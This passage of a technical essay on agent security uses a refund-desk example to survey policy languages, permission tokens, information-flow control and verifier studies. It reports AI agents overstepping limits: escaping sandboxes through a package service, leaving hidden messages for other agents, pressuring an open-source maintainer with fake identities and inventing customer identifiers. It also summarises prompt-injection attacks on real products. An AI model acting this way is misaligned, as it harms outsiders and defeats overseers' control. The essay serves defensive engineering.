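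None of these steps uses the model's reasoning or the wording of the ticket. Even if a customer gained complete control of the model, the gateway would refuse a payment that breached R1. But it would pay a verified customer 150 euros for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition, because no step checks its condition.

The trusted computing base includes the gateway, the database, the approval system and the operating system, all of which have to work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the model may attack these parts, so every interface it can reach must withstand hostile input, just as an operating system must withstand any request from a malicious program.

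### Writing the rules in AgentSpec

A shop with eight conditions can write them directly in code. With hundreds of rules, it helps to have a small language that people other than programmers can read. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed one in which each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. Their introductory example makes an assistant ask its user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. R1 fits the same pattern:

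```
rule @large_refund_needs_approval
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    order_total_above(200)
    !approval_on_file
enforce
    stop
end
```

The rule takes effect just before the agent issues a refund. If every check is true, here that the total exceeds 200 euros and no valid approval exists, AgentSpec carries out the response. There are four kinds of response:

- `stop` ends the run. This protects the money but leaves Anna without an answer.
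- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to continue. At the refund desk, that person has to be a member of staff, since a customer would happily confirm the refund.
- `invoke_action` performs a prepared action, such as requesting approval.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan breaks and lets it choose another action. The choice goes back to the model, so this response suits advice better than hard limits.

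The checks are ordinary functions, usually in Python, and the rule is only as reliable as they are. `approval_on_file` has to compare the order, the amount and the approver, which the rule's short text doesn't show.

AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, by intercepting the function that runs the agent's loop. This makes AgentSpec easy to install, but it only covers actions that pass through the loop, so the shop would still need the gateway for its maintenance script.

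Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories, the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. For a robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run.

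The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results therefore provide little evidence about risks that nobody foresaw, but they suggest that speed is no reason to leave out the checks.

### Rules about meaning and checks on commands

Some of AgentSpec's checks search the text of a program for suspicious commands. For instance, a check against deleting files might look for the command `rm`. But Python can delete a file without `rm`, and a program can assemble the command from pieces at runtime. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the flow of data would make such checks more accurate.

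People write a rule in terms of what an action means, but the check operates on a command or a network connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the *semantic gap*. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had such a gap because it required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the other computer's address, and that request can carry data. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make Claude Code leak a developer's access keys.

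How wide the gap is depends on where the check is.

| Place of the check | What it has to work with | Can it enforce R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A connection to the payment service | No, it can only block all payments or none |
| Harness | The name and arguments of a tool call | Yes, but only for calls through the harness |
| Payment service | The order, earlier refunds and approvals | Yes, on every route |

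The refund desk is fairly easy to protect because "issue refund" is both a tool and the action R1 governs. An agent that can run any command has no such tool. The shop can still get much of the benefit if the operating system blocks every connection except those to the gateways, and the gateways apply the detailed rules.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the caregiver's instructions before the robot moves. Only current sensor data can show that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only continuous control can keep the robot at a safe speed.

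The argument is less strict than the title suggests, since a single component may contain all three stages. Much of it concerns physical movement, which a refund desk doesn't have, but timing matters at the desk too because staff may withdraw an approval after the agent's plan has been checked.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position with eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. For each attack, it identifies the established security principles that the product had violated, in most cases more than one.

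| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | Copilot hid data from a user's emails in a link, and a click on the link sent the data to the attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin had a testing tool that could open its entire file system to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing control codes, which the terminal then carried out |
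| A trusted computing base that attackers cannot alter | 2 | Amp could edit its own permissions |
| Allowance for human weaknesses | 2 | A web page talked an agent into pasting a command into a terminal, a trick that usually targets people |

These counts come from the paper's summary. Its descriptions of the individual attacks add three more violations, which raises the middle three counts to seven, four and three.

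The analysis shows that familiar principles describe these attacks well. It is weaker evidence of how common each kind of failure is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. Describing a failure afterwards is also easier than preventing it. The paper lists separating instructions from data, generating correct policies and controlling information flow as open problems.

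The eleven out of eleven for information flow is probably the most useful figure for someone building a monitor. Information leaks often combine steps that are individually permitted, so the monitor has to remember what the agent has read. A model mixes everything in its prompt, so the monitor should assume that its output may contain any of it. After a few steps, every output counts as confidential, which makes the monitor restrictive. The refund desk can limit the problem by starting each ticket with an empty prompt and opening only one account per ticket.

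### Relying on the model's training and on guards

Many AI developers put more effort into the model itself. They train it to resist hidden instructions and add *guards*, which are separate models that look for harmful inputs or actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that these defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that checks outside the model take engineering work and can make an agent slower and less useful. A well-trained model also handles situations that no rule covers.

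The paper gives two reasons not to rely on these defences alone. Everyday language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what its user has authorised. A model may also refuse a harmful request in one wording and carry it out in another. Adding a guard offers limited extra protection, because attackers have combined text that deceives the model with text that deceives the guard.

A practical reason to keep checks outside the model is that the model can change without notice. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. They report that a provider's update can alter how an agent plans and uses tools even when the team has changed none of its own code or prompts. After such an update, the shop would have to retest the model, but the 256 tests of the gateway would remain valid.

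A guard can also take the monitor's place, such as a second model that reads each proposed refund and answers "allow" or "refuse". With the gateway's code, the shop can claim that no refund breaches the formal version of R1, whatever the ticket contains, as long as the trusted computing base works, but with the second model it can only claim that the model refused a certain share of bad refunds in a test. The shop can't prove the stronger claim for the model because nobody has a precise description of which refunds it will allow after which events. The measured share may also not apply to a customer who keeps rewording a ticket until the model allows the refund.

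Encryption and a language model's judgement can both fail by chance. Cryptographers can calculate a bound on encryption's small probability of failure from stated assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, but no comparable bound exists for the model's judgement.

A guard can still make the judgement that R5 needs, provided the gateway also has to allow the refund. The guard can then only block payments that the gateway would have made, so its mistakes may annoy customers but can't weaken R1. Claude Code similarly combines permission rules, a model that assesses actions and an optional sandbox, which is an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.

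### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a weakness in whatever confines it. An incident in July 2026 strongly supports this objection. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in sandboxes and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The models reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

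OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but some tasks required software packages, so OpenAI let the agents use an internal package service that could download from the internet. The agents found a way to make this service send other requests for them. They also left messages in it, which let agents in separate sandboxes exchange discoveries. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, but the people handling the problem didn't know about the messages, and the agents soon regained both abilities.

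*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the monitor in this incident was incomplete, so the incident doesn't prove that containment is impossible. OpenAI had restricted direct connections but not those that the package service made on an agent's behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The shared storage let information flow between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The agents also had more access than they needed, because the service for fetching packages could reach arbitrary addresses.

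This reply diagnoses the problem correctly, but one could say the same after any escape. Whether engineers can find such gaps beforehand is a harder question. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Because the isolation depended on that service, the service was part of the trusted computing base. Yet it was a large general-purpose product from another company and had the same defect as the operating system that Anderson rejected. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that containment is difficult when it relies on such services.

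The shop should therefore check whether each service the agent can reach can do anything the agent isn't allowed to do. A mail server that fetches images from web addresses is one example. If the agent only needs a few software packages, a read-only copy on a computer without internet access would avoid both problems that OpenAI had. OpenAI now aims to arrange its networks so that breaking into one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet.

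The incident also provides evidence for defences inside and around the model. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI ran both tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, the results suggest that even a company with a good monitor would be unwise to choose a badly behaved model.

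*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three advantages that explicit policies keep even if models become very capable. People can explain each refusal by pointing to a rule, and they can analyze the policy without waiting for an attack. They can also tighten the policy without allowing anything it used to block. If the shop lowers the limit from 200 to 100 euros, the gateway will still refuse every refund it refused before. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because it may fix one behavior and worsen another.

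### The Verifier Tax: what happens after a refusal

A monitor can refuse every forbidden action and still leave a customer without help. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools and written rules, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers also recorded whether the agent broke a rule by changing an order before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit consent or using invented data.

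They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model worked in three set-ups:

- In the first, the model's tool calls went ahead without any check.
- In the second, the model planned a step, proposed an action and then acted as a *verifier* that approved or rejected the proposal on general grounds.
- The third was the same, except that the verifier's instructions also contained the company's rules.

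After a rejection, the model received the reason and could try again. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the third went ahead anyway. The study covered 2,970 conversations across 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each.

The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed, followed by the share that it completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with company rules |
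|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden proposals. The highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, but that model completed almost no retail tasks within the rules. The researchers attribute over 93% of its retail violations to invented identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search succeeded, and the agent gained access to an account without identifying the customer.

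The verifier's instructions probably explain some of the contrast. Under them, it had to approve every tool call that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such calls to establish someone's identity. That rule also covers searches for invented names. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The refund desk could apply the same idea to its first look-up by requiring the name and order number to appear in the customer's ticket.

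The verifier also made the agent use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Sah and colleagues call this extra cost the *verifier tax*.

Agents rarely completed a task after a refusal. Their success rate after at least one intervention ranged from about 21% in airline tasks to almost zero in some retail settings. Some of these figures rest on very few cases, such as GPT-OSS-20B's zero successes after three safety rejections in retail. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit in retail from 10 turns to as many as 80 didn't solve the problem either, as its success rate stopped improving at 30.

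However, the rejections don't seem to be the main reason for the low success rates. Across both set-ups with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the only problem was a rejection. The rate fell to 7.7% when there was also a technical error, such as a badly formed tool call. Compliant success was also close to zero without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B it was somewhat higher with one.

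### What two small models can show

The best combination in the study completed 28.7% of its tasks, and GLM-4-9B never exceeded 5.5% in retail. Even a perfect verifier couldn't have produced many compliant successes with models that failed most tasks anyway. The figures therefore don't predict how often a current leading model would recover from a refusal, and Sah and colleagues say much larger models may behave differently.

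The verifier also differed from the refund desk's gateway because it was the same model as the agent, kept no reliable record of earlier steps, and eventually approved requests if they were repeated. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it barely affected the results, but a payment service must never pay because a request was repeated.

The study does show that a monitor can stop a very high share of forbidden actions while the agent properly helps almost no customers. These two shares are different measurements, whatever the model's size.

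Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the 94% and 5% figures as very low, because no other team has reproduced them. They mention two benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all safety rules, even though no monitor blocked its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

Agent-C is a counterexample. It checks the rules while the model is still writing a tool call and steers it towards a permitted one. On retail and airline tasks, the agent obeyed the rules in every case and completed more tasks than it did without them. This suggests that the effect of rules on task completion depends largely on whether the agent gets a permitted alternative.

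In one conversation from *The Verifier Tax*, for example, a passenger claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed, but the agent was about to pay. The verifier blocked the refund, cited the cancellation rule and suggested involving a human colleague. The agent explained the rule and, when the passenger insisted, correctly transferred the case to staff.

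An agent without such an exit may keep looking for other routes. In the OpenAI incident, 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task seems impossible.

At the refund desk, each refusal should therefore include the agent's permitted next steps, for example "No approval for this order. Request approval or pass the ticket to staff." The message must not contain account data, because a refusal containing the correct postcode would help an impostor pass the identity check. After a third refusal, the harness should end the run and pass the ticket to staff. The shop can compare the number of blocked calls with the number of tickets the agent resolved correctly and within the rules. If a rule mostly blocks refunds that staff later approve, it probably needs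 rewriting.

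## Limiting permissions when the task is not known in advance

The gateway refuses any payment that breaches R1, but the refund agent's permission to look up accounts still covers every customer. Least privilege would limit that permission to what the job requires. An administrator could find out what the old refund program required by reading its code. The program used one ticket queue, one database, one payment service and one mail server in the same way every day.

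The permissions an agent needs depend on the request and on what the agent finds as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At the start, it is clear only that the assistant must search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the assistant must also read the mailbox, look up a Slack name and post a message. The easy solution is to grant every permission the agent might need.

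### Open internet access in a government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents open internet access while measuring how well they could hack simulated networks. The access let the agents download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

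In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had set up. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

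The agents in the OpenAI incident got out through a gap in the isolation, whereas AISI's network settings allowed what its agents did. AISI had intended the access only for downloading tools, but it also let agents open accounts, post code and write to strangers. Nothing enforced the intended limit, and the people running the test hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope.

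Even a well-trained model may not infer the limit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

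The events were few and the conditions unusual, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do this elsewhere. AISI (2026) nevertheless concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Read-only access to a list of download sites would have met the stated need without letting agents post, though the tests would have been less realistic.

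### The confused deputy

Nobody tricked AISI's agents into misusing their access, but outsiders can also exploit broad permissions. Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, using the example of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

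A *confused deputy* is a component that someone has tricked into using its own authority on their behalf. In one example, a compiler held permissions from its operators and took file names from users. When a user without permission to touch the billing file gave the compiler that file's name, the operating system's check passed because the compiler did have permission. The compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using for which file.

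Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies one resource and carries the permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output hands over a token for the output file. The user has no token for the billing file, so they cannot direct the output there.

A refund agent is the same kind of deputy. It holds the shop's permissions and takes its details from customers, who can write anything. The gateway already protects payments by checking that the ticket matches the account. Every other tool, including any the shop adds later, needs the same protection.

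### Roles, task permissions and tokens

There are several ways to grant permissions, and they differ in how much a hostile ticket could misuse.

| Way of granting | What the agent holds during Anna's ticket | What a hostile ticket could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Look-ups, refunds and emails for all customers | Every account |
| Permissions issued per task | The tools that a refund ticket needs | Every account, but with fewer tools |
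| Tokens for single resources | Tokens for Anna's account and her order | Anna's account and order |
| Delegated token that can only shrink | For a helper agent, Anna's token cut down to reading | Reading Anna's account |

A fixed role is the easiest to manage and suits tools that can do little damage. Permissions issued per task help mostly with simple tickets. For a ticket about opening hours, the agent gets only the email tool. Each ticket has to be classified first, and if a model does this, a customer may trick it into choosing the wrong category. The agent would then hold the permissions for a refund ticket, which is no worse than giving it the fixed role.

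Delegation becomes relevant when the agent passes part of its work to another agent. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, show how a token can shrink but never grow. Suppose the shop's servers share a secret key *k*. A token for Anna's account contains its condition in plain text and a code

*t*₀ = MAC(*k*, "account 20817"),

where MAC is a function whose result nobody can forge without the key. To hand on a weaker token, the agent's harness computes

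*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "read only")

and passes on *t*₁ with both conditions, keeping *t*₀ to itself. The server knows *k*, so it can recompute *t*₁ and confirm that nobody has changed the conditions. The helper can add a third condition in the same way. It can't drop "read only", because that would take *t*₀.

Anyone who holds such a token can use it, so the harness should keep it and attach it to tool calls. If the token were in the prompt, the model could paste it into an email. Narrowing permissions along the chain also requires the first holder to have every permission that later holders may need, and at the refund desk that holder should be ordinary code.

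### The permissions for one ticket

For example, Anna's ticket 4711 is about a damaged coffee machine, and she wants 250 of the 320 euros back. When the harness opens the ticket, a permission service, which is ordinary code, lets the agent read this ticket, use its details to search for one account, and send the fixed email that asks for proof of identity. Once the look-up tool has matched the ticket to account 20817 and order 5562, the service grants the remaining permissions.

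| Tool | Limit | Source of the limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up account | Account 20817 | The match made by the look-up tool | After 30 minutes |
| Request approval | Order 5562, up to 320 euros | The order record | After 30 minutes |
| Issue refund | Order 5562, up to 200 euros in total | The order record and R1 | After 30 minutes or one payment |
| Send email | The address on account 20817 | The account record | When the ticket closes |

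A staff member may take a day to approve the 250-euro refund. The service lets the refund permission expire in the meantime and issues a new one for exactly 250 euros when the approval arrives.

Neither the model nor anything Anna writes sets the limits. If the service copied the maximum amount from the ticket, Anna would be setting her own permissions, and the service would be a confused deputy.

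With these limits, a ticket that took complete control of the model could at worst get Anna an undeserved refund of up to 200 euros. It couldn't affect anyone else's account. The gateway should still make its own checks, since a mistake in the permission service would otherwise go uncaught.

The scheme depends on the shop knowing which permissions a refund ticket needs, but some tickets need more than it expects. Suppose Anna writes in about a kettle that Ben gave her. The agent discovers only halfway through the task that the order is in Ben's account, so someone or something has to extend the agent's permissions.

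### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver checks them

Shi and colleagues built Progent to handle this without a person writing rules for every task. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, and can include a *fallback*, such as a message to the agent, a question to the user or the end of the run. Two rules for Anna's refund might look like this:

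```
forbid issue_refund when { not amount <= 200 }
       fallback return "Request approval first."
allow  issue_refund when { account == 20817 }
```

Progent applies the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. It therefore allows a refund of 150 euros to account 20817, returns the message for a 250-euro request, and blocks a refund to any other account. Progent checks each call separately, so two refunds of 150 euros would both pass unless the policy changed in between, which is why the gateway's running total is still necessary.

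A language model writes the first policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything else. As the agent works, the model may propose updates:

1. The model decides whether the latest tool call could require an update. It sees the request and the call, but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't affect this decision.
2. If an update may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
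3. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block.
4. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an automatic update from P to P′ must satisfy A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Lowering Anna's limit from 200 to 150 euros meets this condition. A policy that allowed only 50 euros, but to any account, would count as an expansion because it would permit a payment to Ben that the old policy blocked. The condition guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

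Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks as without Progent. In most of the remaining failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a tool the task needed.

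The updates depend on tool results, which an attacker may have written. Shi and colleagues argue that a deceived model can only propose an expansion, which the solver will flag. But they obtained the figures above with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement guarantees nothing in that setting, so the low attack rates show how well GPT-4o wrote policies and resisted the attacks in this benchmark. The first policy alone, without updates, already cut the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and all expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so human review seems practical.

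Automatic narrowing also carries risks. In the example with Alice's email, the policy first allows Slack messages to anyone, then only to the person whose name a tool returns. An attacker who controlled that result could substitute their own name, and the solver would accept the update because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker. A hostile result could also narrow the policy until the agent can't finish its job.

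Other systems, such as Conseca, also let a model write policies, but Shi and colleagues point out that Conseca has no deterministic check on the policies the model writes. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, add that such designs are hard to compare because they share no formal definition of what they should achieve.

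Like CaMeL, Progent relies on a trusted request. At the refund desk that request never changes, so the shop might as well write the first policy by hand. Progent's policy updates are more useful for unusual tickets like the one about Ben's kettle, with a member of staff approving the added permissions.

### Two permitted actions, one leak

Suppose the staff member lets the agent read Ben's order for this ticket. The agent also has permission to email Anna, so it could now breach R3 by telling her what Ben paid or where he lives. Progent's rules could restrict who receives the email, but the body is free-form text, and no condition on a single call can determine whether Ben's data went into it.

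*Information-flow control* tracks the data instead. Every piece of data carries a label, anything computed from labelled data inherits the labels, and a check at each output compares the label with the destination. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. In one version, the label is the set of people who may read the data:

| Data | Who may read it |
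|---|---|
| Refund terms | Everyone |
| Anna's ticket | Anna, staff |
| Ben's order | Ben, staff |
| Text based on Anna's ticket and Ben's order | Staff |

When data is combined, only people who may read all of its parts may read the result. The new label in the last row is therefore the intersection of the old ones: {Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}. The output check requires every recipient to be in this set, so an email to Anna fails, while a note to a colleague at the desk passes.

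For R3, a monitor can enforce this stricter rule in place of the real one, because it only has to check where the text came from.

A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. Costa and colleagues' basic policy lets an agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Applied strictly, this would block every refund, because every refund starts with a customer's ticket, which is untrusted. The shop therefore needs exceptions. It also needs exceptions for the reader labels, because Anna has to learn whether she gets her money, and in the kettle case that depends on Ben's order.

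### Why labels spread, and how FIDES contains them

A tracker can follow data through each assignment in a conventional program, but not through a model, which mixes everything in its prompt. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the combined label of everything in the conversation. Once the agent has read Ben's order, everything it writes is labelled staff-only, even an answer about opening hours. Because each run starts with an untrusted ticket, all the agent's output is labelled untrusted from the second step on.

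Costa and colleagues cite one way to limit the spread of restrictive labels. Siddiqui and colleagues identify the messages that influenced a reply, then generate the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply gets a less restrictive label and is about as useful as the original.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps restricted data out of the conversation. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content when it makes the call. If the agent needs information about the content, it can query a second model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a variable too, and the agent's conversation takes on the answer's label only if the agent chooses to view the answer.

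The controlled exceptions depend on how much information an answer can carry. FIDES can restrict the second model to "yes" or "no", which passes on at most one bit, and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then permit a consequential action based on one untrusted bit, even though it would refuse one based on free text, which can contain a hidden instruction.

Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo's harmless tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

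| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary loop with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Labels and checks alone halved the ordinary agent's completion rate. FIDES recovered some of the loss, but still completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. About 24 of these points come from hiding data, which led GPT-4o to make mistakes such as confusing variable names. The other 11 or so come from the checks.

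Better models should reduce the first part of the loss. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The second part looks harder to reduce, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues did not use the yes-or-no exceptions in these tests, so an organization that used them might lose less.

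With FIDES's checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. However, the researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use. A shop has to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from, and a field it wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection.

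FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning that restricted data doesn't itself flow to where the wrong person can read it. It doesn't cover what people can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent sends Anna one fixed email when Ben has paid for the kettle and another when he hasn't, neither text contains Ben's data, but Anna can infer whether he has paid. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require forbidding every publicly visible action once the agent might have read something secret.

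### What the LLMbda calculus proves

The stronger property is *noninterference*. It requires that if two runs of the refund desk differ only in Ben's data, Anna can't tell them apart by anything she sees, including which emails arrive.

Enforcing this by tracking labels at runtime is harder than it seems. Consider this fragment of a plan:

```
notify = True
if ben.owes_money:
    notify = False
if notify:
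    send_email(anna, "We will be in touch.")
```

The second assignment runs only if Ben owes money, and a tracker then labels `notify` as Ben's data. If he owes nothing, `notify` keeps its public label, the email goes out, and Anna can infer that Ben has no debts. This kind of leak has been known since the 1970s, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found one in CaMeL.

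LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation carries a label. An agent can start a separate conversation, clear it and run code that the model has written. LLMbda halts a run if adding something to a public conversation would depend on a secret.

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run, and checked the proof in Lean. A model's replies are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ(*q*) be the probability that Anna sees outcome *q* if Ben owes money, and ν(*q*) the probability if he doesn't. Both may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and others stop at a failed check. According to the theorem, there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

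μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*.

If all runs finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and Anna learns nothing. Otherwise, the difference between them is at most the average share of unfinished runs:

½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2,

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the shares of unfinished runs in the two cases. If 2% of runs stop in one case and 4% in the other, the difference is at most 3 percentage points.

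The theorem therefore does not rule out Anna learning something from the fact that a run stopped. One such leak is usually tolerable, but a harness that automatically restarts stopped runs can make the leak serious, because each attempt may reveal another bit.

The theorem needs no assumption about the model, which may be completely under an attacker's control. It does depend on other things:

- The developers have labelled every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
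- The data sources and tools are part of the program. LLMbda doesn't yet model calls to outside systems, so a real payment service would fall outside the proof.
- For the proof to describe the running system, the model's replies must follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation.

LLMbda makes its exceptions explicit. A program can *endorse* an untrusted value, or relabel it as trusted. The guarantee about trust no longer covers that value, but Garby and colleagues proved that the guarantee about secrets still holds, however many values the program endorses. A reviewer can also search the code for each endorsement, whereas it is difficult to tell from a FIDES run whether a value that passed because it was small was an intended exception or a leak.

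An agent built in LLMbda was run three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the runs. CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 38% with them. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so only the 38% figure is clearly lower. With Qwen3.7-plus, the LLMbda agent's completion rate fell from 75% to 63% when it wasn't allowed to endorse anything.

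Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed those contents in its plan, as the task required.

### Exceptions at the refund desk

A refund desk routinely pays out based on text that someone else wrote, so the attack that got through is the kind the shop should expect. Labels can't distinguish an honest complaint from an invented one, but the shop can choose what to endorse. It can take the account and the order from its own records, set the maximum refund from the price, and use the ticket only for a "yes", "no" or "unclear" on whether the terms allow a refund.

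R3 is easier. Most tickets involve one customer, so if each run starts with an empty prompt and uses a single account, the labels never conflict and the agent can write freely to the address on that account. In the kettle case, the shop would keep Ben's order in a variable, have a model without tools decide whether the terms allow the refund, and let code choose between two fixed emails. Anna would then learn one bit that depends on Ben's data, and the shop has decided to accept that disclosure.

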